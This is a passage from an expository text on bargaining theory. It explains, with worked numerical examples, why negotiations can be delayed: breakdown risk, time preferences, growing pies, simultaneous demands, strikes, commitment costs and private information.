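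Many negotiations involve both pressures. If talks break down at a rate of λ per week, the exponents become 1/(λ + r1) and 1/(λ + r2). Suppose talks would last a week on average before collapsing, so that λ is 1, and a collapse leaves both players with nothing. Ruth's share then falls from 67.9% to 52.5%, because her greater patience helps her little when neither player can count on a next round.

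Economists who model wage talks often use the wage a worker could earn elsewhere as the disagreement payoff. Binmore and colleagues warn against doing this with an option that a player can take at any time. Suppose Ruth and Karl are equally patient, offers are frequent, and Ruth could leave at any time to collect 20 elsewhere. She would get 50 by bargaining, and threatening to leave for 20 would not change that, because she would be worse off if she left. If the outside offer were 70, Karl would have to give her exactly 70. A collapse in talks that left her with 20 would be different, because it could happen even though neither player would choose it.

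The result also depends on breakdown leaving no deal. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *Reinterpreting the meaning of breakdown*, points out that negotiators who suddenly have to stop could still accept the last offer. In that model, each refusal carries a chance that the last offer becomes final, and the responder then takes it or gets nothing. This gives the proposer a reason to ask for too much. Suppose the chance is 10% and both players have a discount factor of 0.95. The usual equilibrium gives the first proposer 51.3% of the pie. A proposer who instead demands everything has a 10% chance of getting it all and otherwise settles a round later, for an average of 51.7% in today's value. With a discount factor of 0.9, demanding everything yields only 48.4%, compared with 52.6% from the usual equilibrium offer.

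Immediate agreement is therefore the only outcome at 0.9, while at 0.95 the game has several equilibria, some with delay. At 0.995 both players demand everything in every round until chance makes one of the demands final. Greater patience makes delay more likely here because the players lose less by waiting to see whose demand becomes final.

### Impatience that changes with distance

A constant discount factor implies that a delay of one round costs the same percentage whether it starts today or in ten rounds. To describe other preferences, write d(t) for the value today of one unit received after t rounds. The ratio

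P(t) = d(t + 1)/d(t)

is the fraction of value that survives one further round when the payoff is already t rounds away. A player has present bias if P(0) is no larger than any later P(t), so that no delay costs proportionally more than one that starts now. Constant discounting just meets this condition. A common alternative, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, applies an extra penalty to any delay from the present and a constant factor after that.

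Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2018), in *Time Preferences and Bargaining*, showed that present bias is enough for a unique equilibrium with immediate agreement, even if the players' plans can depend on everything that has happened. If the players value a share of the pie in proportion to its size, only the cost of the first round of delay affects the terms. Suppose Karl loses 20% of value when a payment is delayed from today to the next round, but only 1% for each round after that. Ruth still has a discount factor of 0.9. Her share is 71.4%, the same as when Karl lost 20% in every round. Someone who estimated Karl's patience from his choices between distant dates would use a discount factor of 0.99 for him and predict a share of 9.2% for her.

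Kodritsch (2012), in *On Time-Inconsistency in Bargaining*, an earlier version of the same work, explains why present bias rules out delay. The most dangerous possibility for a responder is that a refusal leads to a bad agreement several rounds later. Let v be the least that Karl can get in any equilibrium in which he makes the next offer. If that equilibrium ends in an agreement t rounds after his offer, his share must be at least v/d(t), or it would be worth less than v to him when he proposes. From today's position the same agreement is t + 1 rounds away and worth at least

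d(t + 1) × v/d(t) = P(t)v.

With present bias, P(t)v is at least P(0)v, which is what Karl would get from the worst immediate agreement in the next round. A delayed agreement therefore cannot be a worse punishment for him than an immediate one, so Shaked and Sutton's argument again leaves only one equilibrium.

If some later P(t) is smaller than P(0), delay can be a harsher punishment. Kodritsch gives an extreme example, restated here with Ruth and Karl. Ruth's discount factor is 10/11 in every round. Karl loses only 1% by waiting one round, but anything two or more rounds away is worthless to him. One equilibrium looks like Rubinstein's, with Ruth offering Karl 90 and keeping 10. In another, she opens by demanding everything and Karl accepts. The table shows the plans that support the second equilibrium.

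| Round | Plan | Why it is a best reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth demands 100 and Karl accepts | Refusing would bring Karl 90 in round 3, which is worth nothing to him now |
| 2, if Karl has refused | Karl demands 100 and Ruth refuses | Karl expects 90 in the next round, worth 89.1 now; an offer that Ruth would accept leaves him only 9.1 |
| 3, if Karl demanded 100 | Ruth offers 90 and Karl accepts | They have returned to the usual equilibrium |
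| 3, if Karl asked for less and Ruth refused | Ruth demands 100 and Karl accepts | They start again from round 1 |

In round 1 Karl would like to refuse and then settle for 9.1 in round 2, which would be worth 9 to him. But he knows that he won't settle in round 2, because the 90 will then be only one round away and he will prefer to wait for it. Ruth can take everything in round 1 because Karl cannot control what he will want a round later.

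This agreement is still immediate, but if Karl makes the first offer, the players begin at the second row of the table. He demands everything, Ruth refuses, and they settle a round later at 10 for her and 90 for him. Together, these shares are worth 98.2 today instead of 100. Karl does not start with a moderate offer because Ruth would refuse it and take the whole pie. Schweighofer-Kodritsch finds that, with less extreme preferences of this kind, agreement can come late, after offers that gradually improve.

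It is unclear how common such preferences are. *Time Preferences and Bargaining* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2015) describes present bias as typical of choices about consumption, and a stronger dislike of near-future delay as common in choices about money. In 2012, Kodritsch had written that it was too early to judge how reliable the evidence on money was. The same pattern could arise under breakdown risk if people give a chance of collapse more or less weight than its probability warrants. In all these cases, the players are assumed to foresee their own changes of mind.

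### A cost too small to show up in the price

All these arguments depend on the proposer being able to adjust an offer finely enough to exploit the cost of a refusal. Van Damme and colleagues showed that if money comes in whole cents and waiting a round for the whole sum costs each player less than a cent, any division is possible, and so are long delays.

Risk aversion makes the condition harder to meet. A player whose utility rises more slowly as the sum grows gains less from the last cent and so has less reason to wait for it. Van Damme and colleagues therefore expect a smaller range of equilibrium payoffs when both players are equally risk averse.

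When offers must be in whole cents, having the lower fixed cost also gives no advantage if the costs are tiny. Suppose each refusal costs Ruth a tenth of a cent and Karl a fifth of a cent. If Karl expects 50 in the next round, he will refuse 49.99 today, because waiting costs him less than the cent he would lose by accepting. Ruth therefore cannot use her lower cost to push him below 50, and the same is true at any other division. A cost of delay can force a particular agreement only if it is large enough to change an offer the players can make.

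### A pie that can grow

So far, delay has reduced what the players could share. Suppose instead that Ruth and Karl can divide 100 today or 130 in the next round, which is the last. Ruth makes the offer today, and Karl makes it in the next round if they haven't agreed. With a common discount factor of 0.9, the later pie is worth 117 today. Karl expects to take all of it, so he would reject even the full 100 now, and they wait. With a discount factor of 0.7, the later pie is worth only 91 today, so Ruth offers him 91, keeps 9, and they agree at once. Delay increases the sum of money in both cases, but it reduces the pie's present value only in the second.

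Whether the players wait doesn't depend on how they would divide the 130. If a coin toss decided who made the last offer, each would expect 65. At a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 58.5 today to each player, and the total is again 117. Today's 100 can't cover both continuation values, so the players wait. At a discount factor of 0.7, the two values add up to 91, which is less than today's 100, so they can agree now.

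In *A Stochastic Model of Sequential Bargaining with Complete Information*, Merlo and Wilson (1995) study a general bargaining game in which the size of the pie and the order of moves can both change at random from round to round, and all the players must consent to an agreement. In *Efficient delays in a stochastic model of bargaining*, Merlo and Wilson (1997) assume that the players share a discount factor and can divide the pie freely. Equilibria in which the players' plans depend only on the current situation then all give the same payoffs, which are efficient. The players agree when today's pie is at least as large as the discounted value of waiting.

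The value of waiting includes the right to wait again. Suppose today's pie is 100 and in every later round it is equally likely to be 60 or 140. The average is 100, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it may seem that waiting is worth only 90. But the players can turn down a pie of 60 and hope for 140 in the following round. If W is the value of waiting, then

W = 0.9 × (½ × 140 + ½ × W),

which gives about 114.5. They should therefore wait today and go on waiting until the pie is 140. They may be unlucky and wait for a long time, but that would not show that they had been wrong to turn down the 100.

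If their discount factors differ, the timing of agreement can depend on who will have the bargaining power later. Suppose Ruth's is 0.9 and Karl's is 0.7, and they can again split 100 today or 130 in a final round. If Ruth would make the last offer, the later pie is worth 117 to her today, so they wait. If Karl would make it, the later pie is worth only 91 to him today, so they agree immediately.

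Waiting for 130 at a common discount factor of 0.9 is efficient. When Karl makes the last offer, Ruth ends up with nothing and would have preferred a share of the 100, but no agreement at either date would make her better off without making him worse off. The delay with equal fixed costs is wasteful, because each player ended up with 40 after costs and could have had 50 at the start. To tell efficient delay from waste, we need to know what the parties could have shared earlier as well as how long they waited. For example, a debtor and its creditors who put off a settlement until the economy recovers may be doing the best they can.

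### A second pie that arrives later

Waiting can also create value by letting the players trade one issue for another. Acharya and Ortner (2012), in *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, describe an economics department with two posts to fill. The first candidate appeals mainly to the political economists, who need the theorists' votes. The political economists would like to promise their support for a later candidate in return, but they cannot make that promise binding. The theorists may therefore hold up the first appointment until their own candidate appears, even though the first candidate might take another job in the meantime.

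In Acharya and Ortner's model, one pie is available now and a second arrives at an uncertain date. One player values the first pie more and the other values the second more. Each round has a randomly chosen proposer. Suppose, for example, that the second pie is certain to arrive in the next round. The first pie is worth 100 to Ruth and 50 to Karl, and the second is worth 50 to Ruth and 100 to Karl. Both players have a discount factor of 0.9.

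If Ruth and Karl divide the first pie today, they will bargain over the second separately, and each can expect half of it. That half is worth 22.5 to Ruth and 45 to Karl today. If they wait and bargain over both pies together, each can get most of the pie they prefer, with an expected payoff of about 96.8 each, or 87.1 in today's value. To settle today, Ruth would need about 65% of the first pie and Karl about 84%. These shares add up to more than the whole pie, so they wait. With a discount factor of 0.5, Ruth would need only about 30% and Karl about 36%, so they would agree at once.

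Acharya and Ortner show that delay becomes more likely as the players become more patient, as they expect the second pie sooner, and as their valuations differ more. If both players value the two pies equally, they agree on how to divide each one as soon as it arrives.

This delay is the players' best reply to their situation, but it still wastes value. If Ruth took the whole first pie today and Karl took the whole second pie tomorrow, their payoffs would be 100 and 90 in today's value, more than the 87.1 each gets by waiting. Without an enforceable contract, Karl cannot rely on this deal, because once Ruth has eaten the first pie she will bargain for half of the second. Agreeing early without a contract is also inefficient, because each player ends up with part of the pie that the other values more.

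The players can reduce the loss if they can divide part of a pie and leave the rest. Acharya and Ortner find that, for some values of the discount factor and the other terms, the players consume some of the first pie immediately and keep the rest to trade when the second arrives. The remainder takes the place of the missing contract because Ruth has to give up some of the second pie to get it.

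## Simultaneous offers, freely timed offers and strikes

In the alternating-offer game, Ruth can profit from Karl's impatience because he must accept her proposal or lose a round. His impatience helps her less when the players make offers simultaneously, choose when to make them, or can take costly action while they disagree. In all the games below, the players have complete information and lose by waiting, yet many of these games have equilibria with long delays.

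### Two demands at once

Negotiators do not always take turns. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, gives the example of collective bargaining in North America, where each round brings a pair of competing offers, exchanged simultaneously in the first round. Dekel (1990), in *Simultaneous Offers and the Inefficiency of Bargaining*, considers delegates who arrive with fixed offers and cannot change them until they consult the people they represent.

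The basic model is the Nash demand game. Ruth and Karl each write down how much of the 100 they want. If the two demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is a Nash equilibrium. If Karl asks for 30, Ruth does best to ask for 70, because she would get less by asking for less and nothing by asking for more.

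Chatterjee and Samuelson (1990), in *Perfect equilibria in simultaneous-offers bargaining*, studied a repeated version. Play continues in rounds until the players make compatible demands, and they then split any difference between those demands. Unlike with alternating offers, discounting does not narrow the possible outcomes.

Suppose Ruth and Karl expect to ask for 70 and 30 in every round, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. In Rubinstein's game this could not last, because Ruth could offer Karl 28. He would take it, since 30 a round later is worth only 27 to him. In the simultaneous game she has no way to use his impatience. If she asks for 72, Karl is asking for 30 at the same time and cannot lower his demand until the next round. The demands add up to 102, so they both lose a round and she gains nothing.

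Equilibria with delay are just as easy to construct. Suppose both players plan to ask for all 100 in each of the first nine rounds and for 50 in the tenth. During the first nine rounds, Ruth could reach an agreement only by asking for nothing, so she does better to wait, and the same is true of Karl. It is even an equilibrium for both players to demand everything forever. Any division at any date can be a subgame perfect equilibrium outcome, as long as both players get at least the zero they would get by never agreeing.

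As Dutta notes, Chatterjee and Samuelson showed that this range of outcomes survives a stricter test, trembling-hand perfection, which requires the players' plans to remain best replies under at least one pattern of increasingly rare mistakes. They also examined universal perfection, which requires this for every such pattern. According to Dekel, who cites a 1989 version of their work, they found that for several equilibrium concepts the set of equilibrium payoffs is at least as large in the repeated game as in a single round.

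### Waiting for the other side to give in

A game with only two possible demands makes it easier to see how long the players might wait. In each round, Ruth and Karl each say "low" or "high". A player who says "low" gets 1 whatever the other says, while a player who says "high" gets 2 if the other says "low". If both say "high", they try again in the next round.

In one equilibrium, Ruth always says "high" and Karl always says "low", and in another the roles are reversed. In either case they agree at once and share 3. But the rules don't determine who should give in. If they are in identical positions and have no convention to follow, we might expect them to behave in the same way. There is only one equilibrium in which they do so and the chance of conceding is the same every round, and in it each player chooses randomly between "high" and "low".

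Let p be the probability that each player says "low" in any round. A player will leave the choice to chance only if both options are equally good. Saying "low" is worth 1. Saying "high" brings 2 with probability p, and otherwise the player faces the same choice a round later, which is worth δ today. Therefore

1 = 2p + (1 − p)δ,

which gives

p = (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

The game ends as soon as at least one player says "low". The table shows how patience affects the wait.

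| Discount factor | Chance that each player concedes in a round | Expected number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 5.8 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 50.8 |

In every row, each player's expected payoff is 1, since conceding in the first round would guarantee that much. They expect 2 in total when they could have had 3. More patient players wait longer, but their expected loss is the same.

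Shorter rounds barely reduce the delay either. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 per week. If the players choose once a week, they agree on average 4.8 weeks after the first round. If they choose once a day, the average is 4.7 weeks, because they have seven times as many chances to concede but are much less likely to take each one. This is a war of attrition, a contest in which each side hopes to outlast the other. It also arises when players may be stubborn by nature.

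### Reading intentions into a refusal

Since the simultaneous game has so many equilibria, Dekel asked which of them survive forward induction. Under this reasoning, when a player makes an unexpected move, the other player assumes it was deliberate and asks what future plan could make it worthwhile.

Suppose the "low" and "high" game has only two rounds and a discount factor of 0.9, and both players expect Ruth to say "high" and Karl "low" in the first round, which would give him 1. Karl says "high" instead. Saying "low" in the second round would then give him only 0.9 in today's value, less than if he had conceded at the start. His refusal therefore makes sense only if he plans to say "high" again and hopes for 2, worth 1.8 today. Ruth infers this and says "low", because otherwise she would get nothing. Since Karl gains by refusing, he would not keep to the original arrangement. The same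 argument rules out the arrangement in which Ruth concedes.

Dekel applied this reasoning to two rounds of the demand game, with money in discrete units. Suppose both players have a discount factor of 0.6 and expect to split the 100 equally. If Karl deliberately misses the agreement by asking for more, he gives up 50. To come out ahead, he must intend to ask for more than 83 in the second round, because anything less would be worth under 50 today. Ruth infers this and leaves him what he wants. An efficient division can survive only if neither player could gain in this way, even by taking almost the whole pie a round later. Dekel therefore finds that each player's share must be larger than that player's discount factor. The two shares add up to 1, so such a division exists only if

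δ1 + δ2 < 1.

When both discount factors are 0.3, any division that gives Ruth between 30 and 70 is stable in this sense. If hers alone rises to 0.6, the range becomes 60 to 70, so patience helps her at first. If it rises to 0.75, no efficient division is stable and some of the pie must go to waste. When the players are equally patient, the stable range narrows around an equal split as their discount factor approaches 0.5, and then disappears. Dekel concludes that patience causes delay. Karl has no private information about his preferences here. He accepts the loss from refusing an offer because the refusal shows that he intends to be tough in the next round.

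The conclusion depends on the game having only two rounds. In Dekel's three-round version of the "low" and "high" game, Karl may say "high" at the start because he intends to hold out to the end, or because he hopes Ruth will concede in the second round and plans to concede in the third if she doesn't. If she thinks the second plan is likely enough, she should hold out too.

Suppose, for example, that the discount factor is 0.9 and that Ruth would concede in the second round with a probability of 19% and otherwise never concede. Karl would then get no more than 1 on average by refusing. He can get 1 immediately by conceding, so he concedes at the start and they agree without delay. Ruth is willing to follow this plan if she thinks there is a 56% chance that Karl would concede in the third round. Dekel shows that this outcome passes the formal stability test even though the players are patient.

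Dekel could not extend the two-round result to longer games, and adds that anyone who finds the result unreasonable might also doubt forward induction in other bargaining models. The result is also of little use for studying very short delays, because with only two rounds, the time lost disappears as the interval between them shrinks.

### Offers at any time

In many negotiations, the parties speak when they wish rather than in assigned turns. Perry and Reny (1993), in *A Non-cooperative Bargaining Model with Strategically Timed Offers*, let each player make an offer at any moment but required a fixed wait before the same player could make another. If the players can react almost instantly, every subgame perfect equilibrium is efficient and resembles Rubinstein's. If reactions take time, agreement may be delayed, and the longest possible delay grows without limit as reactions become slower.

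Slow reactions bring back the problem of simultaneous offers. Suppose Ruth and Karl each need an hour to respond to anything the other does. If both make offers within the same hour, neither can respond to the other's offer before making their own. Dutta reports in *Delay in bargaining games with complete information* that both Sákovics (1993) and Perry and Reny found that simultaneous demands lead to many equilibria, some with delay. Sákovics described the delay as ritualistic. Dutta suggests that we might see it where bargainers follow a norm that serves some wider purpose but wastes value in the particular case.

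The demands in these equilibria have to start far apart. Suppose both players have a discount factor of 0.9 and expect to split a pie of 100 equally ten rounds from now. That split is worth 17.4 to each today, so each must currently demand at least 82.6, or the other would prefer to give in. Five rounds before the agreement, each must demand at least 70.5, and one round before it, at least 55. Both players know the final terms from the beginning, although an observer might think they were gradually moving toward a compromise.

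Smith (1998), in *Rethinking Bargaining Theory*, objects to the advantage Rubinstein's model gives the proposer. If making an offer were so valuable, negotiators would compete to speak first, but real bargainers often wait for the other side to move, and offers often fail. In Smith's model, the players can make offers at any time, and their behavior depends only on what each currently expects to get.

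Suppose that waiting is worth 45 to each player and that they could divide 100 now, so agreement would save 10. In Rubinstein's game, the proposer offers 45 and keeps 55. In Smith's, a player who would gain by making an offer makes it at once, so delay is possible only if neither would gain. Whoever finally makes an offer must therefore expect no more than 45, and the other player gets the whole saving of 10. Each player would like the other to make the offer, so they are in a war of attrition. The responder may even refuse and expect a better offer later, which leaves the proposer worse off than before.

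Smith presents this as an early draft with few results. It does not predict the terms precisely, though it does link the timing of offers to their content. It also allows a player to gain by refusing to make proposals, a source of bargaining strength unrelated to patience.

### A union that may strike

Delay can also return when the players take turns making offers, if they can act between offers in ways that affect their payoffs. In *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents* (Fernandez and Glazer, 1991), a union and a firm alternate wage offers. After each refusal, the union decides whether to strike for that round. During a strike, both sides get nothing. If the union doesn't strike, its members keep working at the old wage while talks continue.

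Suppose the firm's workers produce 100 per round, the old wage bill is 40, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. We can express payoffs as an average per round, with 10% of the weight on the current round and 90% on everything afterward. In one equilibrium, the union never strikes. The firm can then keep paying 40 by refusing anything higher, so the two sides agree on 40 at once.

In another equilibrium the union strikes whenever the firm refuses its offer, but keeps working when it refuses the firm's. Let U be the wage bill they agree on when the union proposes and F the wage bill when the firm proposes. The responder must be indifferent in each case:

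100 − U = 0.9(100 − F)

F = 0.1 × 40 + 0.9U

The solution is U = 71.6 and F = 68.4. The union and the firm still agree at once, but the union gets far more because a refusal now costs the firm a round of profit.

A strike also costs the union a round of wages, so the threat is credible only because the future wage depends on whether the union carries it out. If the union fails to strike when it should, both sides switch to the equilibrium without strikes, and it gets 40 from then on. If it strikes, it gets nothing now and 68.4 in each later round, an average of 61.6.

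When each side has a good and a bad equilibrium, the threat of switching to a side's bad one can sustain a strike. Suppose the firm makes the first offer, the union strikes for three rounds, and they then agree on 56. This gives the union an average of 40.8 per round and the firm 32.1. If the union went back to work early, the players would switch to the equilibrium in which it gets 40. If the firm tried to settle at the start, both sides would then expect the high-wage equilibrium, so the union would refuse anything below 68.4 and the firm would keep at most 31.6. Neither side can do better by ending the strike, although both would have preferred to agree on 56 immediately.

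The length of strike that this construction can support depends on the old wage. If the old wage were 60 instead of 40, the strike could last only one round when the firm moves first, because the union would have more to lose by striking and the firm would have less profit left to protect. Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas (2020), in *Why Are There Strikes?*, regard it as the model's clearest lesson that the longest possible strike increases as the old wage falls and as the firm becomes more profitable.

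In the example, more frequent offers would not remove the waste. As rounds become very short, the worst equilibrium payoffs approach 40 for the union and 30 for the firm, so a strike can still destroy up to about 30% of the value. Fernandez and Glazer's 1989 working paper also covers strikes that take up real time and suggests that the reasoning may apply to tariff wars and debt negotiations.

Chun and colleagues find it hard to learn from this model why strikes happen. The model permits a strike of three rounds, one round or none, and gives no reason to expect one over the others. They also doubt that unions and firms follow such complicated plans for events that never occur.

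### When actions between offers matter

Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, explain why the value of waiting can vary with the history of the talks when players can strike, but not when they can only refuse offers. In Rubinstein's game, acceptance ends the relationship, so nobody can punish a player for accepting an offer. The value of waiting therefore has only one possible level, as in Shaked and Sutton's proof. If the players also interact while they disagree, their payoffs during a disagreement can depend on who broke an earlier arrangement, and so can the value of waiting.

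Not every interaction has this effect. In one of Busch and Wen's examples, restated here with Ruth and Karl, the players bargain over 100 per round. After a refusal, each decides whether to cooperate for that round. If both cooperate, they get 40 each. If only one does, that player loses 20 and the other gets 60. If neither does, they get nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, one equilibrium gives Ruth the usual 52.6% when she makes the first offer.

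In another equilibrium, she cooperates whenever Karl refuses her offer, while he does not. He gains 60 and makes up her loss of 20 in his next proposal. He therefore loses less by refusing, and her opening share falls to 31.6%. If he breaks the arrangement, they return to the usual equilibrium.

Now suppose a player who cooperates alone loses 110 while the other gets 90. Karl would have to pay Ruth more than he gained, so the arrangement is no longer worthwhile. Busch and Wen show that this game has a single equilibrium, in which the players agree immediately. Small changes in the payoffs do not alter the result.

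Players can also threaten to destroy value when they have no other relationship. Dutta calls this money burning and associates it with Avery and Zemsky (1994). Suppose Ruth and Karl are bargaining over cash, both have a discount factor of 0.9, and Karl can destroy a fifth of what remains whenever Ruth refuses his offer. If he never does, the proposer gets 52.6%. But in another equilibrium he would destroy a fifth after every refusal, and he gets 79.5% when he proposes.

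Karl's threat to burn money is credible for the same reason as the strike threat. If he didn't burn the money after a refusal, both players would switch to the usual equilibrium, which would bring him 42.6 in today's value, whereas he can expect 51.5 if he burns it.

The players can again use these two equilibria to support delay. Suppose Karl opens by demanding everything, and a round later they agree on 40 for Ruth and 60 for him. If he offered her 40 at the start, she would refuse, because she would then expect the usual equilibrium, worth 47.4 to her. Offering 47.4 would leave him 52.6, but getting 60 a round later is worth 54 to him. If Ruth asked for more than 40 in the second round, they would switch to the equilibrium that favors Karl. Nobody burns any money, but the option to do so makes the delay sustainable.

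### Unequal patience and future power

The high-wage equilibrium in the strike example needs correcting if the union is more patient than the firm. Suppose the union's discount factor is 0.95 and the firm's is 0.9. The same plan would leave the firm only 20.7 when it proposes. But the firm can do better by making offers the union will refuse and refusing all the union's offers. It would then earn 60 in the rounds when the union works under the old contract and nothing in the rounds when it strikes, for a discounted average of 31.6. Houba and Wen (2007), in *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model*, credit Bolt with finding this problem in 1995. They show that analyses of such games must allow for proposals the proposer wants the other side to reject.

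Delay can also benefit both sides when their discount factors differ. With the same two discount factors, suppose the union works at the old wage of 40 for two rounds before the two sides agree on 70. This is worth an average of 67.1 per round to the union and 35.7 to the firm, and both would be worse off if they agreed on 66 immediately. The impatient firm benefits from low wages now, while the patient union cares more about high wages later. Houba and Wen (2007), in *On Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, find that this kind of delay can be better for both sides than many immediate agreements. In this example, a contract that set a lower wage for the first two rounds would work equally well for both, but the model allows only a constant wage.

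So far, an agreement has put an end to all bargaining costs. Chun and colleagues consider a union and a firm that must negotiate again every round, and that spend money each time preparing for a possible strike. If the union loses a strike, it dissolves, and the firm never has to bargain again. A strike costs each side C, the union wins it with probability λ, and e is the two sides' total spending on preparation per round. No peaceful agreement can satisfy both sides if

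2C < δ(1 − λ)e/(1 − δ).

The right-hand side is the expected saving from never having to prepare again. Suppose the union has an even chance of winning and e is 2. Strikes then occur only if they cost each side less than 0.5 when the discount factor is 0.5, or less than 4.5 when it is 0.9. Patience leads to strikes here because patient parties care more about the future costs that a decisive strike would remove. The assumption that a defeated union disappears is extreme, but Chun and colleagues say that a lasting loss of bargaining power would have a similar effect.

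### Would the players renegotiate?

One objection to wasteful equilibria is that the players can foresee the waste and agree to avoid it. If the union and the firm know they will agree on 56 after three rounds of strike, they could agree on 56 on the first day. Economists call an equilibrium renegotiation-proof if it never puts the players in a situation where both would prefer another situation that the same equilibrium could lead to.

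The three-round strike fails this test. At the start, the union expects an average of 40.8 and the firm 32.1, and both would prefer their position after the strike, with 56 and 44. But the equilibrium in which they agree on a high wage at once passes if we compare the players' prospects only at the start of each round, because any change that helps one side then hurts the other. The objection therefore rules out the delay but still allows a wide range of wages.

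The test is less effective in the repeated demand game because, as Dutta points out, perpetual disagreement passes it. If both players always demand everything, their prospects are equally bad after every round, so the equilibrium contains no better situation for them to move to. Comparing this equilibrium with others would rule it out, but that requires the players to coordinate on an arrangement they have never expected to use.

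Dekel gives another reason for caution. When the players are patient enough, the two-round game has subgame perfect equilibria that are better for both of them than any that survive forward induction. If Ruth and Karl agreed to follow one of these, either could still persuade the other to give way with a deliberate refusal. Two plausible ideas about rational behavior, that players avoid waste and that they draw inferences from unexpected moves, therefore conflict in this game.

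### Demands that are costly to withdraw

Dutta's own model adds one step to the repeated demand game. If the players' demands are incompatible, each player decides whether to stick to their demand or accept the other's offer. A player who backs down suffers a penalty that rises with the amount conceded. For example, a politician who retreats from a public position may lose votes, and a union official may lose the members' support. The idea comes from Thomas Schelling, who saw bargaining as a struggle in which each side tries to commit itself to a favorable position.

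This extra step is enough to rule out perpetual disagreement. Suppose each player loses 4 for every unit they concede, and both have always demanded 100. Ruth could instead demand only 10. If Karl then backed down, he would get the remaining 90 minus a penalty of 40, which is better than never agreeing. Ruth would not back down, since Karl's demand leaves her nothing. A modest demand thus weakens the other player's commitment by reducing the penalty for backing down. The same reasoning rules out very unequal agreements, because a player due to get almost nothing can demand slightly more and expect the other to give in.

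If the costs of backing down are not too small, no subgame perfect equilibrium can have more than a certain amount of delay. Renegotiation-proof equilibria have no delay at all. Let k1 and k2 be the costs to Ruth and Karl per unit conceded, and let ρ stand for (1 − δ1)/(1 − δ2), which falls as Ruth becomes more patient. Dutta shows that Karl's share divided by Ruth's can then take any value

from ρk2/(1 + k1) to ρ(1 + k2)/k1.

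A player who is more patient, or who has a higher cost of backing down, can expect a larger share. The table assumes that both players have a discount factor of 0.9 and the same cost of backing down. The last two columns cover equilibria in which the players' plans depend only on the date and the current demands. These equilibria need not be renegotiation-proof.

| Cost per unit conceded | Ruth's share without delay | Longest delay | Value lost in that delay |
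|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% to 66.7% | 3 rounds | 27% |
| 4 | 44.4% to 55.6% | 10 rounds | 65% |
| 9 | 47.4% to 52.6% | 16 rounds | 81% |

A higher cost of backing down makes the terms of an immediate agreement more predictable but allows longer delays. As the costs become very large, the renegotiation-proof equilibria approach a single division. If Ruth's discount factor is 0.9, Karl's is 0.8 and their costs are equal, that division gives Ruth two thirds, close to her share under alternating offers. But when backing down is impossible, the game is again the repeated demand game, where renegotiation-proofness allows the players to disagree forever.

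Whether agreement comes early in Dutta's model therefore depends on who is bargaining. Dutta considers renegotiation-proofness suitable for negotiators who know each other well and can count on abandoning a wasteful arrangement. Strangers or inexperienced bargainers may be unable to do this, and might begin with extreme demands and lower them round by round until they reach terms both expected from the start.

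## Private information, stubbornness and optimism

In the strike and demand games, delay was possible even though Ruth and Karl knew everything about each other. Most negotiators know less. A seller can only guess what a buyer would pay, and a buyer can't tell whether the seller's "final" price is final. The two sides may also disagree about who will have the stronger position next month. If the amounts they each expect to get by waiting add up to more than today's pie, they can't agree today.

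### Waiting as evidence of a small gain

Suppose Ruth is selling a boat she has no use for, and only Karl knows whether it is worth 100 or 50 to him. At a price of 40, he would gain 60 in the first case and 10 in the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting a round for that price reduces his gain by 6 if he values the boat at 100, but only by 1 if he values it at 50. Ruth has no reason to believe him if he just says it is worth 50, but a long wait is more convincing, because a buyer who values the boat at 100 loses much more by waiting.

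Admati and Perry's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (1987) studies a game in which players take turns making offers, as in Rubinstein's model, but may wait as long as they like before replying. The other player cannot change the offer until the reply comes.

Suppose Ruth and Karl can reply almost instantly. If she knew his value, they would split the gain equally, at a price of 50 or 25. She opens by asking for 50. If the boat is worth 100 to Karl, he can accept and gain 50. He could also pretend that it is worth only 50, wait, and then offer 25, for a gain of 75 at that later date. This is no better than accepting if the wait destroys a third of the value, since two thirds of 75 is 50. If Karl really values the boat at 50, he therefore waits exactly that long, about four years at a discount rate of 10% a year. He then offers 25, and Ruth accepts because his wait has convinced her that the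 boat is worth only 50 to him.

The wait reduces what each gets from 25 to 16.7 in today's value. Ruth could avoid the wait by asking for 33.3 at the start, which Karl would accept in either case. But if she thinks there is a 60% chance that he values the boat at 100, asking for 50 gets her 36.7 on average, so she risks the delay.

Faster replies would not shorten the wait, because it must be long enough to deter an eager buyer from pretending to be less eager. Admati and Perry found that, for some parameter values, this kind of delay occurs in the only equilibrium that satisfies an intuitive restriction on beliefs.

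Waiting reveals Karl's value only because his loss depends on how much he stands to gain. If each round cost him a fixed fee and he did not discount, he would lose the same amount whatever the boat was worth to him. Cramton (1991), in *Dynamic Bargaining with Transaction Costs*, reports that the parties in Motty Perry's 1986 model of this kind trade at once or not at all. Cramton's own model combines discounting with a cost for each round. Unless one side has much lower costs, buyers with high values accept the seller's first offer, those with middling values wait and make a counteroffer, and those with the lowest values leave immediately because haggling would cost them more than they could gain.

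### When both sides hide their values

*Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton, 1992) extends Admati and Perry's game to a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value and may not know whether a deal is possible. The paper opens with a 1969 news report of an American and a North Korean general who sat facing each other for four and a half hours without speaking, while the American waited for the North Korean to propose a recess.

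Cramton's players also begin by waiting. Each would make an early offer if they had a lot to gain, so the longer neither does, the less each expects from a deal. If there is nothing to gain, one of them eventually realizes this and leaves. Otherwise the player who is more eager to trade makes the first offer, and its timing reveals that player's value. The other either accepts or waits again before making a counteroffer, which the first player accepts.

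In one of Cramton's examples, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, each player's value is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The boat is worth 10 to Ruth and 40 to Karl. With a discount rate of 10% a year and almost no minimum time between offers, the model gives the following sequence.

| Time | What happens | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3.0 years | Neither makes an offer | Falls from 100% to 74% |
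| 3.0 years | Ruth asks for 40, which Karl would accept if his value were 70 or more | 74% |
| 3.0 to 9.9 years | Karl waits | Falls from 74% to 37% |
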